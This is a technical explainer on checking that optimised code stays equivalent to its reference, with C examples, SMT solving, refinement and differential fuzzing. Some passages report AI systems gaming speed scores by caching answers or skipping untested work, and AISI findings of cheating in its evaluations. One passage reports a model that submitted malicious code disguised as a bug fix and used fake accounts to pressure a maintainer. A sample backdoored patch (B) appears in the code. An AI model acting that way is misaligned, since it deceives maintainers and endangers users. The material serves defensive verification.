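# Checking that an optimised program still does what its reference implementation does

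## What equivalence checking is and why performance patches call for it

Equivalence checking determines whether two programs give the same results on every input they may receive. Here, one program is the reference, an existing and trusted implementation, and the other is a rewrite of it. A performance patch is a change whose stated purpose is to make code run faster or use fewer resources without changing what it does.

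One example is a function that compares two authentication tags, the short codes that let the receiver of a message check that nobody has altered it. The reference goes through the tags one byte at a time. It computes the exclusive-or (XOR) of each pair of bytes, which is zero only when the two match, combines the results with OR, and returns 1 if the final result is zero. A faster version processes eight bytes at a time, so 16-byte tags take two steps instead of sixteen. Every caller should still get exactly the same answers as before.

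### Why such patches are hard to review

Fast code is often longer, lower-level and less readable than the code it replaces. Even the eight-byte comparison needs extra lines for tags whose length is not a multiple of eight. *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) gives an example of a short loop that writes the value g·i + 3 into position i of an array a, for i from 0 to n − 1. The optimised version replaces the multiplication with a running value that starts at 3. At each step it stores this value in a, then adds g to it. It also reads g from memory once, before the loop, instead of at every step. The two versions agree only if no write into a changes the memory that holds g. Neither version checks i against the bounds of the array, so such a write could happen, but Necula notes that many C compilers assume it does not. The assumption is not written in either loop,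 so a reviewer who compares them line by line will not see it.

Authors attach little evidence to their performance patches. In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) compared 1,130 performance pull requests (proposed changes that maintainers accept or reject) from AI coding agents with 1,130 from people. The two groups reported validation at similar rates, and about half of the validated pull requests in each group gave no performance figure. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers 1,262 performance issues that six agents fixed in 582 repositories. The agents changed tests in 37% of the fixes and supplied a performance test or benchmark in 11%. Maintainers accepted fixes with tests no more often than fixes without them. One pull request in *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) claimed a 7400-fold speedup without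 benchmark code to support it.

These counts cover what authors report, and a project's existing tests may well have run on every patch. But maintainers seem wary. *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025) found that maintainers reject agents' performance pull requests more often than agents' other pull requests, and suggests trouble with trust or verification as a possible reason.

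### Mistakes, shortcuts and sabotage

Even specialists make mistakes when they optimise programs. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, quotes Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, who tested C compilers on random programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid inputs and silently produced wrong code on others.

Shortcuts arise when a program's author is scored on speed. An AI system scored on its running time for a fixed set of inputs can improve its score by storing the answers to those inputs, or by leaving out work that the tests never examine. For example, a tag comparison that checks only the first eight of sixteen bytes does half the work, and it passes any test in which the wrong tags differ from the correct one in those eight bytes. Such shortcuts don't require any intent to do damage. The UK government's AI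 Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, though these score hacking tasks rather than speed.

Harmful changes to a program can be deliberate. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had open internet access and the developers' misuse filters were switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The code was hidden behind a legitimate bug fix, according to *UK Cyber Test* (Gooding), and a human maintainer caught and refused it. *Incident Report* (AISI, 2026) identifies no resulting real-world harm. A performance patch could hide malicious code just as well. People have also planted harmful code in trusted projects,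 as with the 2024 backdoor in the xz compression library.

Testing a sample of inputs protects much better against mistakes than against sabotage. Mistakes often affect boundary cases that a decent test will hit, but a saboteur can make the harmful behaviour depend on a single 64-bit value that no test is likely to contain. A proof that covers all inputs holds regardless of the author's intent.

### The old code as a specification

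Most software is hard to check because nobody has specified what it should do in a form a machine can use. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the test oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing a system's correct behaviour on a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour. For a new feature, the only oracle may be a paragraph of English and a person's judgement. A performance patch has a much better oracle, because the old code can be run on the same input and the results compared. The old code serves as an executable specification that gives the expected result for every input it can handle, including inputs nobody thought of when writing the tests.

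Godlin and Strichman, in *Regression verification*, give three reasons why proving two similar versions equivalent can also be easier in practice than proving one version correct. Nobody has to specify what the program should do, the problem splits naturally into smaller ones, and loops and recursive functions usually come with a ready-made assumption on which to build the proof. Strichman and Veitsman (2016), in *Regression Verification for unbalanced recursive functions*, add that the difficulty depends on how far the two programs differ in meaning, not on their size. They list this among the method's selling points, and it is probably only a tendency for the method to work well on a small edit inside a large program and badly on a completely new algorithm.

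The reference implementation serves as the specification, including its bugs. If it accepts a forged tag, an equivalent patch accepts the same tag. Equivalence also doesn't establish whether the new code is faster; benchmarks have to measure that.

### Equivalence and the three possible verdicts

Written out, the claim behind a performance patch is

> for all x in the allowed inputs, new(x) = old(x)

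where x stands for everything the function reads, and new(x) and old(x) for the results that an observer can see. In languages such as C, where some cases count as undefined behaviour and put no limit on what the program may do, checkers usually ask for the one-sided version called refinement: the patch may do only what the reference allows. Definitions also differ over programs that never finish. Strichman and Veitsman use partial equivalence, which demands equal outputs only where the executions terminate, so that a patch which hangs on some input can still pass. Necula's criterion demands the same termination behaviour too.

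No program can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. For any program P, let old(x) return 0 for every whole number x, and let new(x) run P for x steps, then return 1 if P has finished and 0 otherwise. Both functions always return an answer, and they agree on all x exactly when P never finishes. A general equivalence checker could therefore decide, for any program, whether it ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

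The same construction shows that proving two programs equivalent is harder than proving them different. If P finishes after a thousand steps, trying x = 0, 1, 2 and so on finds the difference at x = 1000, and that one input is enough to refute equivalence. If P never finishes, the search never ends, so establishing equivalence takes an argument that covers all inputs.

*Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) draws the practical consequence: an analysis of the differences between programs has to be unsound or incomplete. A checker that always answers will sometimes be wrong, and a checker that is never wrong must sometimes stop without an answer. That leaves three verdicts:

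- Equivalent: the checker has an argument that covers every allowed input.
- Not equivalent: the checker has found a counterexample, an input on which the two programs differ. Where the programs can run on that input, anyone can confirm the difference without trusting the checker.
- Unknown: the checker has run out of time or memory, or has met a feature it does not support.

The theorem does not apply to many real functions, because they always finish and their inputs have a fixed size. A computer could in principle try every input, but two 16-byte tags can take 2²⁵⁶ combinations of values, which is too many to try in practice. A checker may therefore still have to return the third verdict. Lopes and Regehr's *Alive2 Part 1* describes Alive2, a checker for compiler code that restricts how it treats loops. This makes its problem decidable, but it still often times out.

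Some tools have no separate "unknown" verdict and report such cases under another verdict. Necula's tool reported an error whenever it could not follow a transformation, and for some optimisations it raised these false alarms in about 10% of the functions. Tests invite the opposite mistake, because people are inclined to read a run without failures as "equivalent" when the result is "unknown".

### Intermediate representations and SMT solvers

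Many checkers work on a compiler's intermediate representation (IR), a simpler language into which the compiler first translates source code. The compiler then rewrites the IR in a series of passes to make the program faster, and finally turns it into machine code. The IR in Necula's paper consists of assignments to temporary variables, reads and writes of memory, function calls and returns, labels and jumps. In the IR of LLVM, the framework used by the C compiler Clang and many others, the line `%r = sdiv i16 %x, %y` divides one signed 16-bit number by another and puts the quotient in `%r`. IR makes explicit the number widths and order of steps that source code often leaves implicit, and it has far fewer constructs for a checker to handle than C++ or Rust. The result of the check applies only to the IR, so whatever the compiler does afterwards needs a separate check.

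An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) takes a logical formula with unknowns in it and looks for values that make the formula true. The unknowns can be integers, arrays or bit-vectors, which are numbers of a fixed width that wrap round on overflow, as they do in a processor. To check equivalence, one gives the solver the opposite claim, that the two programs differ somewhere. With x an unsigned 8-bit number:

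```
x * 2 ≠ x << 1       no solution
(x * 2) / 2 ≠ x      solution: x = 128
```

Shifting a binary number one place to the left doubles it, so the first formula has no solution, and replacing `x * 2` with `x << 1` is safe for all 256 values of x. The second formula has a solution at x = 128, because 128 · 2 is 256, which wraps round to 0 in eight bits, and halving 0 gives 0 instead of 128. Replacing `(x * 2) / 2` with `x` would therefore change the program, and the solver returns an input, such as 128, that proves it. Solvers typically translate such a formula into one about single bits and rule out large groups of values at a time instead of trying each value, which is why they can often handle 64-bit inputs. They can still time out, and Lopes and Regehr name floating-point operations, wide integer divisions and complex memory operations as common causes.

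### Testing, translation validation and verified compilers

Testing runs both programs on some of the inputs and compares the outputs. Differential testing goes back to McKeeman's *Differential Testing for Software* (1998). He ran the same automatically generated test program through several C compilers and treated any difference in the results as a possible bug. This takes computer time, but nobody has to work out the right answer for each test. McKeeman recommended the method for cases where a new implementation has to duplicate the behaviour of an old one. It needs no mathematical model of the language, but McKeeman acknowledged that "Testing is always incomplete", since it gives no information about inputs that nobody tried.

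At the other extreme, developers can prove the compiler itself correct once, and the proof then covers every translation it makes. CompCert, a C compiler, is the standard example. In *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases*, Lopes and Regehr point out that CompCert's makers designed it for verification from the start, and that verifying an existing production compiler is too hard because nobody can recover the high-level algorithms from the mass of arithmetic, loops and memory operations. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman also point out that every change to the compiler, however minor, means redoing the proof, which tends to freeze the design.

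Pnueli and his colleagues proposed an alternative, translation validation, which checks each run of a compiler instead of proving the compiler itself correct. An analyser takes the program before and after translation and produces either a proof that the translated program correctly implements the original or a counterexample. A separate, much simpler program then checks the proof. They applied this method to the translation of SIGNAL, a language for systems that react continuously to their surroundings, into C.

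Two years later Necula applied the idea to the GNU C compiler, comparing the IR before and after each pass on programs as large as the Linux kernel. Compilation took four times as long. His method pairs up points in the two programs and finds equations that should hold there. For the loop with g·i + 3, the equation is that g·i + 3 equals the running value. The method assumes the equation holds at the start of an iteration, follows both programs through that iteration, and shows that it holds again, since g·(i + 1) + 3 is the old running value plus g. Together with the starting value of 3, this proves the equation for any number of iterations. The proof requires g to stay unchanged, which the validator assumes just as the compiler does, so it would approve the optimised loop even though a stray write to g could make the two versions differ.

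A performance patch needs the same kind of check as a single compiler run. Nobody can prove a human programmer or a language model correct once and for all, but the check that Pnueli and his colleagues proposed depends only on the two programs, not on how the new one was produced. Patches are harder to check, however. Necula could rely on each compiler pass changing the program in a limited way, and used heuristics to recognise what it had done. A patch may replace the entire algorithm, and then a person or tool has to work out from scratch which points in the new program correspond to which points in the old.

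## Stating what the patch must keep the same

The first step in checking that new(x) = old(x) for every allowed x is to choose which unit of code to compare, which inputs to allow, which results to observe, and which relation those results must satisfy. The checker's verdict holds only for those choices.

An optimised function can meet its definition and still break a program that calls it, as a login flaw in the databases MySQL and MariaDB shows. To check a password, the server compared two values with memcmp, a standard C function that returns zero if two blocks of memory match and a positive or negative number if they don't. The C library glibc had a version of memcmp optimised for newer processors. Tomas Hoger, in a comment on Lieskovsky's bug report *CVE-2012-2122 mysql* (2012), explained that the definition of memcmp fixes only the sign of a nonzero result, and that the optimised version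 often returned multiples of 256. The server stored the result in a single byte, which turns any multiple of 256 into 0, and it took 0 to mean that the password was right. Golubchik (2012), in *Security vulnerability in MySQL/MariaDB sql/password.c*, estimated that a wrong password had about a 1 in 256 chance of being accepted, so anyone who knew a user name could get in with any password after some 300 attempts. Many builds were not affected because the compiler had substituted its own memcmp.

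The optimised memcmp passes a check that compares only the signs of the return values, which are all that memcmp's definition specifies. It fails a check that compares the exact values, and it also fails a check of the whole login routine.

### The tag comparison and five patches

The C function below compares two authentication tags byte by byte. The receiver computed tag `a`, tag `b` arrived with the message, and both are `n` bytes long, usually 16.

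```c
int ref(const uint8_t *a, const uint8_t *b, size_t n) {
    uint8_t d = 0;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++) d |= a[i] ^ b[i];
    return d == 0;
}
```

Suppose five authors each submit a faster version. The code below leaves out the parameter types, and `load64` reads eight bytes as one 64-bit number.

```c
int A(a, b, n) {              // eight bytes at a time
    uint64_t d = 0;
    size_t i = 0;
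    for (; n - i >= 8; i += 8) d |= load64(a + i) ^ load64(b + i);
    for (; i < n; i++)         d |= a[i] ^ b[i];
    return d == 0;
}

int B(a, b, n) {              // A, plus one value that always passes
    if (n >= 8 && load64(b) == 0x7C3A91E5D2086BF4) return 1;
    return A(a, b, n);
}

int C(a, b, n) {              // stops at the first difference
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++) if (a[i] != b[i]) return 0;
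    return 1;
}

int D(a, b, n) {              // routine depends on the processor
    if (cpu_has_avx512()) return A(a, b, n < 8 ? n : 8);
    return A(a, b, n);
}

int E(a, b, n) {              // ignores everything after byte 4,096
    return A(a, b, n < 4096 ? n : 4096);
}
```

| Patch | Where it differs from the reference | What the check must include to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nowhere, apart from being faster | Nothing to expose |
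| B | `b` starts with the fixed value and is not equal to `a` | Every possible value of the first eight bytes of `b` |
| C | Only in time, which depends on the position of the first wrong byte | Time, or the branches taken and addresses read |
| D | The processor has AVX-512 instructions, and the tags first differ after byte 8 | The processor's features, as part of the input |
| E | The tags first differ after byte 4,096 | Lengths above 4,096 |

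Patch B lets anyone who knows the fixed value forge any message. Patch C lets an attacker who can measure its running time precisely enough work out a valid tag one byte at a time. Patch E may be harmless. If every caller uses 16-byte tags, it is equivalent to the reference on every input it will receive. But in a general-purpose library, where nobody knows all the callers, it is a serious fault.

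### The unit of comparison

The usual unit is a single function. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) checks one function at a time and explains why this is enough for a whole program. Under its relation, a function that receives acceptable inputs gives acceptable outputs, so each caller can rely on the functions it calls. The argument requires every change to stay inside one function, so if a patch moves work from a function into its caller, the unit has to contain both.

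A check that compares the programs over too small a unit can reject correct patches. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) discusses a loop that draws one row of the Mandelbrot set and adds up the number of steps each pixel takes. The original program resets its variables x and y at the end of each pixel, and the optimised version resets them at the start of the next. In one run, (x, y) is (0, 0) in the original and (5, 0) in the optimised version between two pixels, but both programs finish with the same total. A check that required the variables to match after every pixel would reject this patch.

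Checking a larger unit hides differences that do not reach its callers. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) describes a function `shrink` that trims a box. The old version fails to reduce the height, and the new version fixes this. A caller that reads only the width returns the same value with either version, so it passes, but a caller that reads the height might not. For a performance patch, comparing all the function's outputs seems the safest place to start. If the checker then reports a difference that looks harmless, someone can widen the unit to include the callers and check whether the difference affects their results.

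### The allowed inputs

A precondition is a formula, such as `n <= 4096`, that describes the set of allowed inputs. These inputs include the arguments, memory, global variables and, for patch D, the processor's features.

Some inputs arrive while the code is running, for example from a clock or a network. When both versions call an outside function, Charalambous and colleagues treat its responses as part of the input, so both versions receive the same ones. Otherwise, two runs of the same program could count as different.

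Stating preconditions also exposes hidden assumptions. Necula's optimised loop was correct only if no write into the array changed g. Anyone checking the loop can either state this as a precondition, which callers must then satisfy, or allow arrays that overlap g, in which case the patch fails the check.

### The observed results

Comparing only the return values is rarely enough. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a loop that continues while `str[i] != 0 && i < len`, and a version with the two tests swapped. An AI agent called them equivalent because both versions require the same two conditions. But the first version reads `str[i]` before it checks that `i` is in range, so it can read past the end of `str`. A check has to detect memory errors to distinguish the two versions.

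Lopes and colleagues check the return value, the contents of memory and whether the function has triggered undefined behaviour. They also forbid the new function from making calls that the old one did not. Charalambous and colleagues count a new memory leak or out-of-bounds access as a failure even if every returned value is unchanged. But their relation does not cover termination, and neither does Strichman and Veitsman's partial equivalence.

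The number and order of calls matter when the code acts on the outside world. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites IronFleet, a distributed system with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Its specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once, although the implementation ensured this. A patch could have dropped that guarantee without violating the specification. Comparing the patch with the old code would reveal the loss if the check counted the effects of a repeated request.

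A performance patch is supposed to change running time, but the time taken by the tag comparison should still not depend on the contents of the tags. A check can test this by comparing leakage traces, which are the branches and memory addresses that an execution exposes.

Each extra behaviour that a check compares also produces more reports of harmless differences. Comparing the exact return value of memcmp would have flagged the optimised version for every program, including the many that look only at the sign. But one caller in MySQL depended on more than the sign, so it seems better to compare everything at first and to drop a behaviour from the check only after someone has shown that no caller depends on it.

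### Refinement

Compilers need a relation that is weaker than equality. A new function refines an old one if

> for every allowed input x, the behaviours of new on x are a subset of the behaviours of old on x

If the old function has only one possible result on an input x, the new function must give the same result. If the language allows several behaviours, such as different orders for evaluating the arguments of a C call, the new function may keep just one of them. Undefined behaviour counts as the set of all behaviours, so where the old function's behaviour is undefined, the new function may do anything.

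Popescu and Lopes, in *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization*, give the example of compilers replacing `a + b > a` with `b > 0` for signed integers to save an addition. If a is 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit value, and b is 1, then a + b is −2,147,483,648 on a processor whose numbers wrap round, so `a + b > a` is false while `b > 0` is true. A check that required equal results under wraparound would therefore reject the change. But signed overflow is undefined in C, so the original expression has no fixed result on this input. The two expressions agree whenever a + b does not overflow, so the change is a refinement.

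Even ordinary compilation would fail a check that required identical behaviour, because each stage defines the result in more cases than the one before. Lopes and Regehr point out that C guarantees the sum of two `int` values only within a range that may be as small as −32,767 to 32,767. LLVM's IR typically extends this to the full 32-bit range, and the processor then wraps sums that fall outside it. Lopes and colleagues add that compilers exploit undefined behaviour so often that a checker that ignored it would raise too many false alarms to be practical.

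Refinement works in only one direction. Replacing the string loop that reads before checking the range with the one that checks first is a refinement, but the reverse is not, because it adds an out-of-bounds read.

### Where the reference is undefined

The freedom that compilers need also leaves a gap. Lopes and Regehr show a function that divides x by y, and a replacement that does the same except that it returns 8888 when y is zero. Alive2 accepts the replacement, because division by zero is undefined in the original. The number 8888 is harmless there, but the same rule would accept this addition to the tag comparison:

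```c
if (b == NULL && n > 0) return 1;
```

If a message arrives without a tag and the caller passes a null pointer (one that points to no valid memory) for `b`, the reference reads through that pointer. This is undefined behaviour and in practice usually crashes the program. The patched version accepts the message. It refines the reference, but it lets an attacker skip authentication by leaving out the tag.

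Popescu and Lopes describe how such a gap created a security vulnerability in the Linux kernel. A function read through a pointer and then tested whether the pointer was null. Reading through a null pointer is undefined behaviour, so the compiler assumed the pointer was not null and removed the test.

A patch to speed up glibc's memcpy caused trouble in the same way. memcpy copies a block of memory, and C leaves its behaviour undefined if the source and destination overlap. The old version copied upwards from the lowest address, and this happened to work for many overlapping copies. Torvalds (2011), in *memcpy acts randomly (and differently) with overlapping areas*, reported that the new version broke existing programs, including Flash, and that its behaviour depended on the processor. Developers replied on glibc's Sourceware bug tracker that the new memcpy follows the specification. They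 decided to keep the old behaviour for programs already compiled and give the new version to newly compiled ones. A refinement check would have passed the patch, because C allows any behaviour when the blocks overlap. Comparing the two versions on overlapping blocks would have exposed the difference, at least on the affected processors.

One remedy is to show that the reference never reaches undefined behaviour on any allowed input. This can be proved, or the reference can be run under a tool that detects such errors, which gives weaker evidence. Torvalds mentions that people used tools like valgrind to find an overlapping memcpy he had introduced into git. For the tag comparison, the precondition would be that `a` and `b` each point to n readable bytes. Someone then has to show that every caller satisfies it, and the attempt would uncover a caller that passes a null pointer.

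A stricter remedy is to count undefined behaviour in the reference as a failure of the check. The null-pointer patch then fails if the allowed inputs include a null pointer, whatever the new code does with it. The maintainers have to decide what the function should do in that case before they accept a faster version. This seems right for security-critical code, though it means that whoever submits the patch has to deal with old bugs.

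Compiler options can also remove some of the undefined cases. With `-fwrapv`, signed overflow wraps round, so replacing `a + b > a` with `b > 0` is no longer a refinement. Popescu and Lopes used such options to switch off various kinds of undefined behaviour in 24 programs, and found that exploiting undefined behaviour brought minimal speed gains overall. They warn that giving out-of-bounds memory accesses a defined result would slow programs down a lot, so these accesses still need a precondition or a separate check.

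Charalambous and colleagues use conditional equivalence, which has a similar gap. It requires the two versions to agree only where the old one satisfied a chosen property, such as running without memory errors. That suits a bug fix, which should change the program's behaviour where the old version violated the property. A performance patch has no reason to change that behaviour, and anyone who also wants to fix a bug can submit the fix separately.

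### Preconditions that hide a difference

An explicit precondition can remove inputs from the check just as undefined behaviour does. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that swaps upper and lower case and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote the precondition `c >= 'A' && c <= 'z'` for this method, and the verifier accepted the specification. The method also handles `'+'` and `'~'`, which the precondition excludes. If a patch returned a space for `'+'`, a proof of equivalence under this precondition would still succeed.

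In the tag example, the precondition `n <= 4096` excludes exactly the inputs on which patch E goes wrong, and `n <= 8` does the same for patch D. A reviewer could easily accept the first, since 4,096 bytes looks like a sensible limit for a tag. If no input satisfies the precondition, every program meets the specification, as *VerusEval* (2026) notes. Alive2 detects this extreme case by first checking whether the precondition is always false, and Charalambous and colleagues report such a proof as inconclusive. Neither check would catch `n <= 4096`, because many inputs satisfy it.

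Misu and colleagues measure how many valid inputs a precondition admits, where an input is valid if the reference implementation returns normally on it. Reviewers of a patch can do the same with inputs recorded from tests or real use. The proof establishes nothing about the recorded inputs that the precondition excludes. This check is only as good as the records, so it won't reveal that `n <= 4096` excludes long tags if nobody has recorded one. Taking the precondition from the callers or the documentation is safer than taking it from the author of the patch.

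The author should not supply the reference either; the old code should come straight from the repository. Of the 14,936 specifications that passed the verifier in the same study, 840 came with program code that a language model had altered, so the verifier had checked a different program.

### Three relations for floating-point results

Computers round most floating-point results, so the order of additions can change a sum. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits. From 16,777,216 (2²⁴) up to twice that value, it can represent only even whole numbers. Take a = 16,777,216, b = 1 and c = 1:

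```
(a + b) + c  =  16,777,216 + 1  =  16,777,216
a + (b + c)  =  16,777,216 + 2  =  16,777,218
```

In the first line, a + b should be 16,777,217, which lies halfway between two representable numbers and rounds down to 16,777,216. Adding c gives 16,777,216 again for the same reason. In the second line, b and c are added first to make 2, and adding that to a gives exactly 16,777,218.

There are three common ways to define agreement between floating-point results:

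- **Equal bits:** the two programs return exactly the same bit pattern.
- **Equal within a tolerance:** the difference is at most some allowed amount, often t + r·|old|, with t a fixed margin and r a fraction of the old result.
- **Equal over exact real numbers:** the two formulas agree if every operation is carried out without rounding.

Realistic values for the tolerance are t = 0.01 and r = 2 × 10⁻⁷, which *Effect of Abstractions and Prompting Strategies on LLM-Guided High-Performance Optimizations* (2026) used to validate C code that language models had optimised. For a value of 16,777,216, they allow a difference of about 3.4. The table compares the reference (a + b) + c with two patches on the input above, one that reorders the sum and one that wrongly leaves out b and c.

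| Patch | Result | Equal bits | Within tolerance | Equal over exact reals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + (b + c) | 16,777,218 | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| a | 16,777,216 | accepts | accepts | rejects |

On this input, requiring equal bits wrongly accepts the faulty patch and wrongly rejects the reordered sum. A second input, such as a = b = c = 1, exposes the faulty patch under both equal bits and the tolerance, because the patch returns 1 instead of 3. The reordered sum can fail the tolerance too. With a = 16,777,216, b = 1 and c = −16,777,216, the reference returns 0 and the reordered version returns the correct sum, 1. The tolerance for this input is only 0.01, so the check rejects the more accurate program.

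A patch's output should match the reference bit for bit if the patch has no reason to change the arithmetic, for instance because it only moves data around. This requirement is too strict for many legitimate optimisations. *RESOLVE* (2026) lists reordering a sum, multiplying out a bracket and using a fused multiply-add (an instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding), all of which can change the last bits of a result.

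A tolerance allows such changes, but *RESOLVE* objects that someone has to choose it, and "that choice decides which bugs stay visible". The choice need not be arbitrary. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) increases the tolerance with the number of terms in the sum, in proportion to its square root for most number formats. It also requires infinities and NaN (the value for an undefined result such as 0/0) to appear in the same places in both outputs. *Towards Verified Compilation of Floating-point Optimization in Scientific Computing Programs* (2025) derives a rounding bound for the fused multiply-add and proves that the results stay within it if all the numbers are finite.

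Checking equality over exact real numbers needs no tolerance and catches even a tiny missing term, but it misses differences that arise only in machine arithmetic. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) describes an AI-written program meant to replace negative numbers with zero. The program was correct over the reals, but in 32-bit arithmetic it differed from the reference on one input, negative zero, which it returned unchanged where the reference gave positive zero. A check with a tolerance would accept this because the two zeros compare as equal, yet dividing 1 by them gives infinities of opposite sign.

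Rounding can also change which branch a program takes. The optimised Mandelbrot loop computes 2xy as (x + y)² − x² − y². The two expressions are equal for real numbers, but floating-point rounding can make their results differ slightly. That difference could move a pixel's value across the limit at which the loop stops, changing the step count by one or more.

*Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) treats the problem much like refinement. The reference is a formula over the real numbers, together with a list of the places where an implementation must round and to what precision. The reference does not fix the order of additions, so each input has a set of legal outputs, and a correct patch must produce one of them. If a patch saves time by storing partial sums at lower precision, it rounds in places that are not on the list, so it does not count as correct even if its results fall within a generous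 tolerance.

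## Comparing outputs on generated inputs: differential fuzzing and property-based testing

The easiest way to compare a patch with its reference is differential testing, which McKeeman used on C compilers. For almost any pair of functions, a differential fuzzer can generate inputs, run both versions on them, and report every input on which the results differ.

### How a differential fuzzer works

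A fuzzer feeds large numbers of partly random inputs to a piece of code. The manual for LLVM's *libFuzzer* describes a widely used one for C and C++. LibFuzzer repeatedly calls a short function, the fuzz target, with an array of bytes. For the tag comparison, the fuzz target can treat the two halves of the array as the two tags and stop the program if the versions disagree:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
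    size_t n = size / 2;
    if (ref(data, data + n, n) != patch(data, data + n, n)) abort();
    return 0;
}
```

Many functions need a generator that turns raw bytes into inputs satisfying the function's precondition. Binary search, for example, works only on sorted lists, and random lists are rarely sorted. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) uses a language model to write the generator from the reference and at least one example input. For binary search, the model's generator produces sorted lists of distinct integers. It sometimes picks the number to search for from the list and sometimes draws it separately, so the tests cover both successful and failed searches.

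The generator can be wrong too, so DIFUZZI checks it first. The generator must compile and turn 100 random byte sequences into inputs without an error or a timeout, and the reference must return normally on all of these inputs. If a check fails, DIFUZZI sends the error messages to the language model for another attempt, and it stops after three failed attempts. The checks seem to work, since only 8 of about 459,000 generated inputs made a reference fail. But they detect only invalid inputs, so a binary-search generator that never produced an empty list would pass all three.

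After each run, the fuzzer records which parts of the code the input reached. If the input reached a new part, the fuzzer adds it to a collection called the corpus. It makes new inputs by mutating those in the corpus, for example by changing a bit, inserting or deleting bytes, or joining pieces of two inputs. The libFuzzer manual illustrates this with a function that crashes only on inputs beginning with `HI!`. Three random bytes have a 1 in 16.8 million chance of matching. But the function checks one letter at a time, so an input beginning with `H` reaches new code, and the fuzzer keeps it and can find the `I` by mutating it. In the manual's example run, libFuzzer found the crash after about 2,000 inputs.

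A differential fuzzer should measure this coverage in both programs, as DIFUZZI does. Patch B adds a branch that the reference lacks, so coverage of the reference alone could not guide the fuzzer to it.

When comparing results, DIFUZZI counts two runs as agreeing if their outputs are identical or if both programs fail. It looks only at return values and printed output, so it would miss a patch that wrote the wrong data to a file. *Kaizen* (2026) describes a tool that compares GPU programs with their AI-written translations and lets the user set the tolerance for floating-point results. Both versions should get the same random seed and clock time.

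Not every difference in output is a fault. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the evidence of a fault is strongest when the input satisfies the precondition and the expected result follows from the requirements.

Finally, the tool shrinks the failing input by removing or simplifying parts of it, keeping each change only if the two versions' outputs still differ. Suppose patch E fails on two tags of 8,192 random bytes. Shrinking could reduce them to 4,097 bytes, all zero except the last byte of one tag. The difference disappears at 4,096 bytes, so the reviewer can find the faulty line from the length alone.

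### Generating tags that nearly match

The fuzz target above is a poor test of the tag comparison. Two random 16-byte tags are equal with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so in practice every test compares two different tags and both versions return 0. A patch that always returned 0 would pass. Coverage doesn't help the fuzzer find matching tags, because the reference takes the same path through its loop whether or not the tags match.

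A better generator builds one tag from the other:

```
a = n random bytes
b = a copy of a
in half of the tests, change one byte of b at a random position
```

The unchanged pairs check that the patch accepts a correct tag, and the changed pairs check that it detects a single wrong byte. The table gives the chance that one test with different tags exposes each patch. The figure for patch D assumes that the processor has AVX-512.

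| How the test makes the tags | Patch B | Patch D | Patch E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random tags of 16 bytes | 2⁻⁶⁴ | 2⁻⁶⁴ | 0 |
| One byte changed in a copy, 16 bytes | 2⁻⁶⁴ | 1/2 | 0 |
| One byte changed in a copy, 8,192 bytes | 2⁻⁶⁴ | 99.9% | 1/2 |

With the better generator, ten changed pairs of 16-byte tags have a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing to expose patch D. But on a processor without AVX-512, patch D behaves exactly like patch A, so no choice of tags will expose it.

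Only long tags expose the error in Patch E. By default, libFuzzer generates no inputs above 4,096 bytes when it starts without a corpus. kcc (2017), the developer who set this limit, notes that it also affects runs that start from very small samples, as 16-byte tags would be. The fuzz target splits each input equally between two tags, so neither can exceed 2,048 bytes. Fuzzing would therefore miss the error, however long it ran, unless someone raised the limit.

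Patch B survives every generator in the table, because none of them makes the fixed value more likely than any other.

The better generator also misses some honest mistakes. Suppose the eight-byte version combines the differences with XOR instead of OR. If both halves of a 16-byte tag are wrong in the same way, the differences cancel and the patch accepts the tag. Changing one byte never produces this case, and two random tags produce it with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. To find this mistake, the generator has to make the same change in both halves. Whoever writes a generator therefore has to anticipate the mistakes a patch might contain, and a saboteur can look for one that the generator does not cover.

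### Testing properties instead of comparing outputs

A property-based test checks whether a general statement about a program holds for many generated inputs. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) divides such a test into a generator, which draws the inputs, and an oracle, which decides whether the result is acceptable. Programmers usually write these tests with a library such as QuickCheck for Haskell or Hypothesis for Python. Hypothesis draws 100 inputs by default and tries to shrink any failing input to a simpler one that also fails.

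"The patch returns the same result as the reference" is one such property. Other properties are useful when the reference is slow, missing or wrong. If the reference takes a minute for each input, a day of testing on one processor allows only 1,440 comparisons. A property of the fast version can be tested without running the reference. A comparison also can't reveal a bug that both versions share.

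A round-trip property requires one operation to undo another. For example, decompressing a compressed file should give back the original. A metamorphic property relates the results of two calls whose inputs differ in a known way. For instance, sin(π − x) should equal sin(x), and a test can check this without having the correct value of either.

The tag comparison should have at least these two properties:

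- **Symmetry:** swapping the tags does not change the result, so f(a, b, n) = f(b, a, n).
- **Sensitivity:** f(a, a, n) = 1, and changing any one byte of the second tag makes the result 0.

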